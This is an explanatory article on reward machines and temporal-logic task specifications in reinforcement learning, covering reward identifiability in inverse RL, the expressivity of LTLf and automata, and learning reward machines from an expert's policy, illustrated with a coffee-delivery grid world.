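# Reward machines and temporal-logic specifications as restricted classes of objectives

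## What is a symbolic task specification, and what ambiguity is it meant to reduce?

A symbolic task specification states what an agent should achieve in a formal language whose vocabulary consists of named facts, such as "at the coffee machine" or "at the office". Its two main forms are the reward machine, a small finite-state machine that takes these facts as input and outputs rewards, and the temporal-logic formula, a logical statement about the order in which things must happen. Both are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. An engineer can write a specification by hand, or a learner can infer one from behaviour. A learner that considers only short symbolic objectives has far fewer possible explanations of the behaviour to choose from than one that considers every possible reward function.

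### A task whose reward depends on history

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated office as its running example. It is a grid with a coffee machine, a mail room, an office, four locations marked A to D, and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. One task is "fetch coffee, then go to the office". The agent earns a reward of 1 for completing it and 0 otherwise.

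The usual mathematical model of such a setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here the cells of the grid), a set of actions (the four moves), a starting state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. It also has a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return of a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return. In the standard model, the reward R(s, a, s′) depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and "Markov" refers to this lack of memory.

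The coffee task does not fit that model. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) works through a run on a 12 by 9 version of the grid. The agent starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and walks down twice to the office at (4, 4), where it earns a reward of 1. If it instead skips the coffee and walks straight down from (4, 6), its last step has the same starting cell, action and destination. The correct reward is now 0, so no function of a single step can give the right reward in both runs.

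The two runs differ in the events along the way. A proposition is a named yes-or-no fact about the current situation, such as "at the office". A labelling function takes each step and returns the set of propositions that hold after it, and the sequence of these sets over a run is the run's trace. The first run has the trace ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ and the second ⟨{}, {}, {office}⟩. A rule based on traces can therefore assign the right reward, provided that the labels preserve enough of the history to determine it, as Parac and colleagues require.

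A reward machine for this task needs only two working nodes (its internal states, called nodes here to distinguish them from environment states). It stays in the first node until "coffee" holds, then moves to the second, where it gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office. If the agent tracks the current node as well as its own cell, the reward depends only on the present situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work again.

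### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. A given policy is normally optimal under more than one reward function, so Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing the whole set of these functions. A constant reward is the extreme case, because it makes any behaviour optimal.

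Less trivial alternatives are also easy to construct. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

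Along a run, the added terms cancel in pairs because each step subtracts, for leaving a state, what the previous step added for arriving there. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy.

The results can look odd, as in this example from the last leg of the coffee task, with γ = 0.9. The agent is in the hall and already has the coffee. It can enter the office directly or go through the lounge first. Entering the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The shaping potentials are 2 for the hall, 5 for the lounge and 0 for the office.

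| | Original reward | Scaled by 10 | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to office | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Hall to lounge | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Lounge to office | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| Return, direct route | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Return, via the lounge | 0.9 | 9 | −1.1 |

The direct route is still best under the shaped reward, by the same margin of 0.1 as under the original, even though the individual step rewards look like those of someone who likes the lounge and dislikes the office. An observer watching the agent walk straight to the office cannot tell which of the three columns gives the reward it is optimizing.

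Real agents make mistakes, and an observer can learn about an agent's reward from them. A common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return available after that action and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. With β = 1, the agent in the hall takes the direct route 52.5% of the time under the original reward and 73.1% of the time under the scaled one. An observer who knows β can therefore tell these two rewards apart, but can't distinguish the original from the shaped reward, which also gives 52.5%.

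Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds in general. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to shaping and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leaves its average reward unchanged. An optimal policy determines much less, since it shows which actions are best but not by how much. The reward for stepping from the hall to the lounge could be −50 and the optimal agent would behave the same way.

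Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure how much about the reward function remains undetermined after observing an agent's behavior. They study an agent that gets a bonus for acting randomly, so that it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, and they assume the observer knows its policy exactly. They show that for any assignment of long-run values to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. The policy gives no information about which assignment is correct. Counting the numbers involved makes this plausible. On a grid of 108 cells with four moves, specifying a reward for each move in each cell takes 432 numbers. The policy supplies only 324 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must sum to 1. That leaves 108 free numbers, one for each cell.

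More or richer data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses. The note traces this result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the observer also learns nothing about the reward for events that never occur.

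Cao and colleagues show that the policies of two agents with the same reward function together determine that function up to an added constant, provided the agents' discount factors or environment dynamics differ enough. Applying this result requires finding two such agents and knowing that they share a reward function.

This ambiguity matters little if the learner uses the inferred reward only in the environment it came from, since all the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour there. Skalse and Abate prove that the candidates can lead to different behaviour if the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

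In a related problem, known as goal misgeneralisation, a system that learns directly from reward can do well on all its training data and still pursue a different objective elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, agents often missed it and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but the training levels did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state more generally that a training level gives no signal against an unintended goal if every policy that is optimal for that goal is also optimal for the intended one. Agents' choices are still partly predictable when training leaves the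 goal open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects, a choice that training had not constrained. Using one score per object, they could predict which object an agent would reach more often for about 90% of held-out pairs.

### Fewer candidates, on two conditions

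A learner can rule out most reward functions from the start instead of gathering more varied behaviour. It does this by restricting its hypothesis class, which is the set of objectives it can consider. The version space is the part of that class consistent with the data so far. New data can only remove members from the version space, and a smaller class has fewer to remove.

Skalse and Abate show that restricting the class of reward functions never increases the ambiguity and can eliminate one type of it entirely. For instance, if each function in the class rewards only a single transition, no two of them differ by shaping. The restriction does not have to be symbolic. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) build rewards from known features and find that this prior knowledge makes the reward easier to identify.

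A symbolic restriction reduces the number of tasks that could explain the coffee run. Suppose the learner considers only tasks of the form "reach p" or "reach p, then q", where p and q are different propositions from the eight in the office grid. This gives 8 + 56 = 64 candidates. The trace ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ satisfies three of them: "reach the coffee machine", "reach the office", and "reach the coffee machine, then the office". If the learner also assumes that the agent takes the shortest route and stops when it has finished, it can rule out the first two. An agent whose task was only to reach the coffee machine would have stopped after one step, and one whose task was only to reach the office would not have made the detour. This single demonstration therefore leaves only "reach the coffee machine, then the office".

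This result depends heavily on how little the language can express. Suppose each task also includes a list of things to avoid, as in the reward machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues that ends the run without reward when the agent breaks a decoration. The demonstrated walk made none of the six other propositions true, so any subset of them could be on the list, and 2⁶ = 64 versions of the coffee task fit the walk equally well.

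Requiring an objective to be a reward machine does little by itself to restrict it. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine with one node can express any ordinary single-step reward function, if its rewards may depend directly on the environment's states and actions. A learner that allows such machines therefore faces all the ambiguity of shaping again. The class narrows when rewards can depend only on labels, the list of propositions is short, and the machine has few nodes. Even then, some ambiguity usually remains. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) calls the inference problem ill-posed because several reward machines can make the same policy optimal. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, therefore aim to recover a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one but may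 differ from it.

A small version space is useful only if the hypothesis class contains the intended objective. Suppose the agent's intended objective is to fetch coffee, then collect the mail, then go to the office. None of the 64 simple candidates describes this task. A learner that only checks whether the trace satisfies a task may settle on "coffee, then office" and stop collecting the mail. If it also checks whether the trace is a shortest route for the task, it may find that no candidate fits, which at least reveals a problem. Skalse and Abate say that the benefit of a restricted class in their own result also depends on the class containing the true reward.

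The symbols must also mean what the designer intended. The labelling function grounds each symbol, meaning that it connects the symbol to what it stands for in the world. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes an office with ten states in which the learner's labelling function is wrong about where "coffee" and "office" hold. No reward machine over those labels can reproduce the true reward, so every candidate eventually conflicts with the data.

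A labelling error is harder to catch when it agrees with the data. If the labelling function marks the tea machine as "coffee" and every demonstration passes both machines, the specification "coffee, then office" fits them all, but the agent may deliver tea. According to Parac and colleagues, most methods for learning reward machines assume an error-free labelling function, while real sensors and trained detectors rarely meet that standard.

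## How do reward machines and temporal-logic formulas define an objective?

A reward machine defines an objective by assigning a reward to every step of a run. A temporal-logic formula instead separates the runs that satisfy it from those that don't. Software can translate any formula about finite runs into a reward machine, but some reward machines have no equivalent formula.

### The reward machine

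Formally, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨N, n₀, P, δ, ρ⟩:

- N is a finite set of nodes, and n₀ is the node in which every run starts.
- P is the set of propositions. A label is any subset of P, and 2^P is the set of all labels.
- The transition function δ: N × 2^P → N gives the next node, based on the current node and the latest label.
- The reward function ρ: N × 2^P → ℝ gives the reward for that same node and label.

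Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine. In their general version, each node outputs a reward function over environment states and actions. They needed this for a simulated running robot, which loses a little reward whenever it applies large forces to its joints. A machine can also have terminal nodes, which end the run. Parac and colleagues use two, an accepting node for success and a rejecting node for irreversible failure.

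The following machine describes the coffee task with the added rule that the agent must not step on a decoration. Its nodes are Start, Carrying, Done (accepting) and Failed (rejecting). No cell of the office grid has two marks, so each label contains at most one proposition.

| Current node | Label | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {coffee} | Carrying | 0 |
| Start | {decoration} | Failed | 0 |
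| Start | any other | Start | 0 |
| Carrying | {office} | Done | 1 |
| Carrying | {decoration} | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | any other | Carrying | 0 |

The machine processes the successful run from the previous section one label at a time:

| Agent's cell | Label | Node before | Node after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | {} | Start | Start | 0 |
| (3, 6) | {coffee} | Start | Carrying | 0 |
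| (4, 6) | {} | Carrying | Carrying | 0 |
| (4, 5) | {} | Carrying | Carrying | 0 |
| (4, 4) | {office} | Carrying | Done | 1 |

The reward comes with the fourth move, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. A longer route would give a lower return, even though the machine has no rule about speed.

If the agent fetches the coffee but steps on a decoration on its way to the office, the trace is ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {decoration}⟩. The machine moves through Start, Start, Carrying, Carrying and Failed, and the run ends with a return of 0. If the agent instead reaches the office without the coffee, the label {office} leaves the machine in Start, so the agent gets no reward for arriving but can still go back for the coffee.

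### Combining the machine with the environment

The ordinary Markov decision process that results from tracking the node is called the product. Its states are pairs ⟨s, n⟩ of an environment state and a node. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The labelling function L produces the label L(s, a, s′), which determines the rest:

next node: n′ = δ(n, L(s, a, s′))

reward: ρ(n, L(s, a, s′))

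The probability of moving from ⟨s, n⟩ to ⟨s′, n′⟩ is the environment's probability of moving from s to s′ if n′ is the node given by δ, and 0 otherwise. None of these expressions refers to anything before the current step, so the reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next state, as the standard model requires. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy for the product earns the same expected return as it does in the original task.

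In the coffee task, stepping down from (4, 5) to the office at (4, 4) gives a reward of 0 from the pair ⟨(4, 5), Start⟩ and 1 from ⟨(4, 5), Carrying⟩. The best action can also depend on the node. At (4, 6), the agent should go left for the coffee if the node is Start and down toward the office if it is Carrying.

This construction enlarges the state space. The 108 cells and two working nodes make 216 pairs in which the agent has to choose an action. Adding history to the state is an older idea than reward machines. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, trace it to work by Bacchus and others in 1996. They see the main challenge as adding as little information as possible, because most solution methods slow down as the number of states grows. The construction also relies on correct labels. If a faulty sensor misses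 the coffee, the machine stays in Start and a proper delivery earns no reward.

### Tasks that need the extra memory

Designers can sometimes avoid the extra nodes with a well-chosen single-step reward, but not always. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. For each kind, they prove that there is an environment and a task that no single-step reward function can express.

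One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up, always down), and the reward should make these four better than all others. A simpler example of the difficulty has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states. Any policy that picks an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so using the same action in both states is optimal too, even though the objective excludes it.

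A reward machine can express the grid task if its propositions record the direction of each move. It needs a start node, one node for each direction, and a Failed node. The first move selects a direction node, and any later change of direction leads to Failed with a reward of −1. All other rewards are 0, so the agent maximizes its reward by picking a direction and keeping to it.

Extra nodes don't help with another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The policies produce identical runs, so no reward based on the run can favour either. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) rules out such preferences by assumption, and reports that a richer state resolves the other kind of counterexample.

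These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward function could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. For a finite environment, the check takes polynomial time and produces a suitable reward function if one exists. They also show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. Their examples do not establish exactly which tasks are expressible. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three ways of ranking policies.

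### Temporal-logic formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds statements about time to ordinary logic. It began as a language for specifying how concurrent computer programs should behave. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTLf, the version for finite traces. Its formulas combine propositions using "not", "and" and two temporal operators, next (X) and until (U). Whether a formula is true depends on the position in the trace. For a trace with positions 0 to m:

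- A proposition is true at position i if the label there contains it.
- X φ is true at i if i is not the last position and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some position j, with i ≤ j ≤ m, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

"Eventually φ", written F φ, abbreviates "true U φ" and holds if φ is true now or at some later position. "Always φ", written G φ, abbreviates "not eventually not φ" and holds if φ is true from now to the end. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

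The trace ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ satisfies X coffee, because "coffee" holds at position 1. It satisfies F office and G ¬decoration, where ¬ means "not". It satisfies ¬office U coffee, because the agent is not at the office before it reaches the coffee machine. It does not satisfy G coffee or X office.

The whole coffee task becomes

G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office),

where ∧ means "and". The nesting expresses the order: at some point the agent is at the coffee machine, and from that point on it eventually reaches the office. Since "eventually" includes the present, a label containing both "coffee" and "office" would also count. In an environment where that could happen, a designer who wants the office visit to come strictly later can write F (coffee ∧ X F office).

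### Finite and infinite traces

LTL has the same operators as LTLf, but its traces never end, so the same formula can have a very different meaning. On an infinite trace, G F A means that the agent keeps returning to location A forever, which is a natural way to specify a patrol. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, the same formula only requires A to hold at the last position. This is because "eventually A" must be true at every position, including the last, which has no later position where A could hold. F G A, "eventually always A", also only requires A to hold at the end. Other combinations are still useful on finite traces, such as G (request → F coffee), which requires coffee at or after every request.

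Checking the two versions also requires different kinds of automata. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) explains that LTL formulas translate into Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if it passes through an accepting node infinitely often. LTLf formulas translate into deterministic finite automata. These have nodes and a transition function like a reward machine's, but they have a set of accepting nodes instead of rewards, and they accept a trace that ends in one of those nodes. According to *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019), a finite automaton is also enough for some LTL formulas. These include formulas that some finite beginning of the run is enough to satisfy, such as F (coffee ∧ F office), or to violate, such as G ¬decoration.

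In reinforcement learning, a formula is easy to turn into a reward when runs are finite. If every run lasts H steps, the designer can give a reward of 1 at the end if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. A policy that maximizes expected reward then maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

This can fail with infinite runs, even for a task as simple as "eventually reach the goal". *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The fast action reaches the goal immediately with probability 1/2, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever. The slow action moves the agent to a waiting state, where it has probability ε of reaching the goal at each step. The slow action is the right choice under the formula because it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

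Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and sets γ = 0.9. The expected return is γ/(2(1 − γ)) = 4.5 for the fast action and εγ²/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)) for the slow one. If ε = 0.01, the slow action's return is 0.74, so the agent learns the wrong behaviour. The slow action has the higher return only if γ is greater than 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 here, so a designer who doesn't know ε can't tell how high γ must be.

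Jothimurugan and colleagues report a more general theorem. For some formulas over infinite runs, no choice of reward function and discount factor ensures that the policy with the highest reward is also the most likely to satisfy the formula in every environment, even if rewards can depend on history, as they do in a reward machine. Learning is also limited. No algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for "eventually reach the goal" after a number of samples fixed in advance, unless it knows something more about the environment. An arbitrarily small change in a transition probability can reduce the best policy's chance of success from 1 to 0, and no fixed number of samples is enough to detect every such change reliably.

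### Turning a formula into a machine

One way to translate an LTLf formula is to work out, after each label, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. Each distinct requirement becomes a node. The table below does this for the coffee formula.

| Node | What remains to satisfy | After {coffee} | After {office} | After {decoration} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office) | Carrying | Start | Failed |
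| Carrying | G ¬decoration ∧ F office | Carrying | Done | Failed |
| Done | G ¬decoration | Done | Done | Failed |
| Failed | false | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Any other label leaves the node unchanged. After the first coffee, the agent could satisfy the formula by going to the office, or by fetching another coffee and then going to the office. Both options include a visit to the office, so the formula simplifies to "eventually office" in the step from Start to Carrying.

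Done is the only accepting node, because a run that ends in Start or Carrying leaves an "eventually" unfulfilled, and the formula is already false in Failed.

This automaton has the same four nodes as the reward machine above, but it doesn't stop at Done, because the formula forbids breaking a decoration even after the delivery. In Camacho and colleagues' construction, the machine outputs the reward whenever a step leads into an accepting node, so the agent would get another 1 for every step after the delivery as long as it avoids the decorations. A designer can prevent this by ending the run at Done. Camacho and colleagues instead change the formula to require that, once the agent has the coffee, it is at the office only at the last position.

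General-purpose translators first produce an automaton in which the same label may lead from one node to several nodes, and then a deterministic one whose nodes are sets of the first automaton's nodes. Each stage can increase the size exponentially, so the final automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Brafman and colleagues say that the size is manageable in most cases. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that each node of the deterministic automaton takes little memory to store, even if there are exponentially many, and that checking a single transition takes polynomial time. A program can therefore generate nodes as a run reaches them instead of constructing the whole automaton in advance. Whatever the method, the automaton accepts a trace if and only if the trace satisfies the formula, as *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) states.

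### What each language can express

A set of traces is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those traces. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, reward machines can make any regular distinction between histories. This covers sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions.

LTLf can express only some regular sets. It can't express "the trace has even length", an example from De Giacomo and Vardi, or "the agent has visited A an even number of times". An automaton for the second property needs two nodes, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, switches whenever the label contains A, and accepts in Even. As a reward machine, it could output a reward of 1 each time it returns to Even.

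To see why no LTLf formula can do this, consider only the traces in which A holds at every position and nothing else ever does. These traces differ only in length. On them, the truth value of any LTLf formula stops changing once the trace is long enough:

- A proposition has the same value at every length.
- If the values of φ and ψ stop changing, so do those of "not φ" and "φ and ψ".
- The value of X φ at length m is the value of φ at length m − 1, so it stops changing one step later.
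- φ U ψ is true at length m if ψ is true at length m, or if φ is true at length m and φ U ψ is true at length m − 1. Once φ and ψ have stopped changing, this rule gives either a constant or the same value as at the previous length.

"An even number of visits" switches between true and false with every added step, so no formula can match it.

A finite automaton is counter-free if repeating the same sequence of labels never takes it around a cycle of several nodes. The automaton with nodes Even and Odd is not counter-free, because repeating {A} makes it alternate between them. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) describes how to translate every counter-free automaton into LTL, although the formula can be doubly exponential in the automaton's size.

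The choice of propositions can matter more than this difference. A switch that toggles a light is a practical example of counting to two, and LTLf cannot express "the agent has pressed the switch an even number of times". But if "the light is on" is itself a proposition, a formula can refer to it and leave the counting to the labelling function.

De Giacomo and Vardi added regular expressions to LTLf to create LDLf, a logical language with the full power of finite automata. In the worst case, satisfiability is no harder to decide for LDLf than for LTLf. Brafman and colleagues use LDLf to specify rewards, with examples such as "before each entry to a restricted area, get permission".

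Neither reward machines nor these logics can count without a limit. A machine can require exactly three coffees by using a separate node for each, but it can't check that the agent has delivered as many coffees as letters. Consider a machine with k nodes and runs that begin with 0, 1, 2, …, k coffees. There are k + 1 counts, so at least two of them, say 2 and 5, must lead to the same node. If two letters follow, the machine has to treat both runs alike, although only the first has equal numbers of coffees and letters. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that going beyond regular sets would require giving the agent an external memory.

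Limiting the number of nodes still leaves a large hypothesis class. The machine for the coffee task, for example, has two working nodes and two terminal ones. The office grid has nine possible labels, one for each of its eight propositions and one for an empty cell, so a machine of this size needs a next node for each of the 18 combinations of working node and label. Each next node can be any of the four, which gives 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, ways to fill in the transitions. The previous section's small language of "reach p" and "reach p, then q" has only 64 candidates. A learner that can consider every machine of this size therefore needs much more data, or a strong preference for simple machines.

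### Combining small specifications

Symbolic specifications are compositional, which means that a designer can build a large one from smaller ones and work out its meaning from theirs. The simplest way to combine formulas is to join them with "and", which corresponds to running their automata side by side. Each node of the combined automaton is a list of nodes, one from each part, and the automaton accepts when all the parts accept. The number of nodes is at most the product of the parts' sizes, and is often smaller after merging nodes whose differences don't affect what follows.

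In the coffee example, F (coffee ∧ F office) needs three nodes: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, and delivered. G ¬decoration needs two: nothing broken and something broken. Together they make six combinations. Once a decoration is broken, progress with the coffee no longer matters, so the three combinations with a broken decoration merge into Failed, leaving the four nodes found above.

The designer can also reuse a pattern. "Deliver coffee and mail, in either order" is the same formula written twice with different propositions:

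F (coffee ∧ F office) ∧ F (mail ∧ F office).

Each part has three nodes, so there are nine combinations, but many have the same remaining requirements. For example, if the agent still needs the mail, it will have to visit the office again anyway, so it doesn't matter whether it has already delivered the coffee or is still carrying it. Merging these equivalent combinations leaves five: nothing yet, coffee only, mail only, both, and done. Toro Icarte and colleagues draw a machine of this shape for the same task.

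Camacho and colleagues write a specification as a list of pairs (r : φ), where the agent receives r whenever its run so far satisfies φ. If delivering the coffee and delivering the mail each have their own reward of 1, an agent that delivers only one still earns something, whereas if the two formulas are joined with "and", it earns nothing until it has delivered both.

Designers can also put tasks in sequence. Jothimurugan and colleagues write "Eventually l₁; Eventually l₂" for a visit to l₁ followed by a visit to l₂. With machines, designers can do the same by sending the accepting transition of one machine to the start node of the next.

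The best behaviour for a combined specification can differ from a combination of the best behaviours for its parts. In the office grid, the quickest way to get coffee is to go to the nearest machine, but another machine may be on a shorter overall route to the office. An agent that learns "get coffee" and "go to the office" as separate skills, each completed as quickly as possible, will miss the shorter route.

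### Early results on learning, and a later extension

Toro Icarte and colleagues developed reward machines mainly to speed up learning. Reinforcement learning usually treats the reward function as a black box, even though someone had to program it. An agent with access to the machine can learn more from each step. If an ordinary agent reaches the office without coffee, it learns only that this earns no reward. With the machine, the agent can also calculate what the same step would have produced in the Carrying node, and so learn how to deliver coffee before it has ever held any. The method, called counterfactual experiences for reward machines, does this for every node after every step.

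It learned faster than standard algorithms run on the product in the grid and moving-ball environments. The difference was largest when the standard algorithm rarely found reward. In one task, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible. Agents trained with the new method completed nine laps on average, while the standard algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation. A second method, which learned a separate skill for each transition of the machine, often learned faster at first but settled on worse policies, for the reason given above. It did best on a different running task, a straight course with several checkpoints, where completing each stage quickly is close to the best overall plan. Both methods needed more computation per step, and both required the agent to have the correct machine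 and labelling function from the start.

A yes-or-no formula gives the agent little guidance until the agent satisfies it. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) therefore uses a version of LTLf in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "eventually" takes the largest value over time, and "always" takes the smallest. For a robot balancing a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the tilt reaches 0.209 radians. Their program turns such a formula into a machine that also stores numbers and outputs the formula's current value as the reward.

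They compared graded formulas with yes-or-no formulas and with each environment's original handwritten reward in 12 standard environments. Average task completion was higher with graded formulas than with yes-or-no ones in 11 of the 12. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm upwards, completion rose from 5% to 95%, but in most of the others the gain was a few percentage points or less. The handwritten reward did best in nine environments. Adalat and Belardinelli attribute the differences between the two kinds of formula entirely to how well a designer can define the graded propositions. Defining them was often difficult in grid worlds, because straight-line distance ignores obstacles and can draw the agent towards a dead end.

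## How much of a reward machine does an expert's full policy reveal?

A reward machine as small as the one for the coffee task has about 69 billion possible sets of transitions. Shehab and colleagues ask how far an expert's behaviour can narrow these possibilities when the learner has nearly ideal information. Their learner knows the environment's transition probabilities, the correct label of every state, and the exact probability of each action the expert might take after every history up to a certain length, but it sees neither the rewards nor the machine's nodes. This information singles out one machine in some tasks, but in another it leaves more than a thousand that further observation would not rule out.

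The expert is optimal in a particular sense. It maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ(rₜ + λHₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at step t and Hₜ is the entropy of the expert's action probabilities, −Σ π(a) log π(a). Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so λ sets how much the expert values acting randomly. Exactly one policy maximizes this sum. It is the Boltzmann-rational one, with β = 1/λ and future entropy bonuses included in Q. Such an expert takes every action sometimes, so its runs can cover every history the environment allows. The main experiments use γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

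### Turning choices into constraints

The expert's policy depends on the environment state and the current node. Since the learner can't see the node, Shehab and colleagues describe the same behaviour in terms of the labels so far. Their prefix tree policy gives, for each state s and each label history σ that can end in s,

π_tree(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, n),

where n is the node the machine reaches after σ. A prefix tree policy of depth l covers histories of at most l labels. Each state has exactly one label in this setting, and the label of the starting state counts as the first in the history.

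Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given labelled environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. This learner can never tell such machines apart. Machines that give the same reward for every label sequence are policy-equivalent, but machines that give different rewards can be too. For machines with a single node, the definition reduces to the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. The definition is specific to an environment because a machine may have transitions that no run in that environment can trigger.

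The method relies on the lemma that if the expert's action probabilities in some state differ after histories σ and σ′, then σ and σ′ lead to different nodes. This holds because the expert's action probabilities depend only on the state and the node. The converse is false, because an expert can behave identically in two different nodes.

The lemma also holds for a suboptimal expert, provided its policy depends only on the state and the node. Correct labels matter more than optimality. If the labelling function marks the tea machine as "coffee", the expert can behave differently after two histories that look identical to the learner, and then no reward machine over those labels can fit its behaviour.

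Shehab and colleagues' first example is a patrol of four rooms on a 4 by 4 grid. The agent must repeatedly visit rooms A, B, C and D in that order, and its moves sometimes slip into a neighbouring cell. The true machine has four nodes, which can be called Need A, Need B, Need C and Need D. The machine leaves each node only when the agent reaches the room in that node's name.

An expert in a cell of room B still needs to visit A if its history is just B, but needs to visit C if its history is A then B. It therefore favours different moves in the same cell, so the two histories must lead to different nodes.

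The learner passes all such pairs to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical constraints. There is one variable for each possible transition, which is true if label k leads from node i to node j. With four nodes and four labels, this makes 64 variables. The constraints are:

- Each label leads from each node to exactly one node.
- The two histories in each pair end in different nodes.
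- If label k leads to node j, then another k leaves the machine in j. Shehab and colleagues call this non-stuttering, and it is optional.

To express the second constraint, the program arranges the variables for each label k in a matrix B_k, with a row for each current node and a column for each next node. It starts with the vector e = (1, 0, 0, 0), which marks the starting node, and multiplies it by the matrix for each label in the history, in order. The result marks the node where the history ends. For the pair above, the two results are eB_A B_B and eB_B, and the constraint requires them to mark different nodes. A machine with one node can't satisfy this, so a single pair rules it out.

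The learner begins with one node and adds more until the solver finds a solution, so it returns a smallest machine that fits.

The non-stuttering condition suits tasks in which it doesn't matter how long the agent stays somewhere. It lets the learner shorten A, A, A, B to A, B, which removes many redundant pairs. But it also excludes some legitimate tasks. The Even and Odd machine from the previous section violates it, because each additional A switches the machine's node.

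### Recovering the rewards

The solver returns the reward machine's transitions but not its rewards. From the transitions, the learner can build the product of the machine and the environment and determine the expert's policy for each pair of state and node. Finding the rewards is then an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem, with the extra condition that the reward depends only on the node and the label. The learner solves it with a method that Shehab and colleagues published in 2024.

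This is where the entropy bonus is essential. For an expert of this kind, every pair x = ⟨s, n⟩ and action a satisfy

λ log π(a | x) = E[ρ(n, L(s′)) + γV(x′)] − V(x),

where L(s′) is the label of the next state, x′ is the next pair and V is the long-run value of a pair, including future entropy bonuses. The learner knows the left side and the transition probabilities, so these are linear equations in the unknown rewards ρ and values V.

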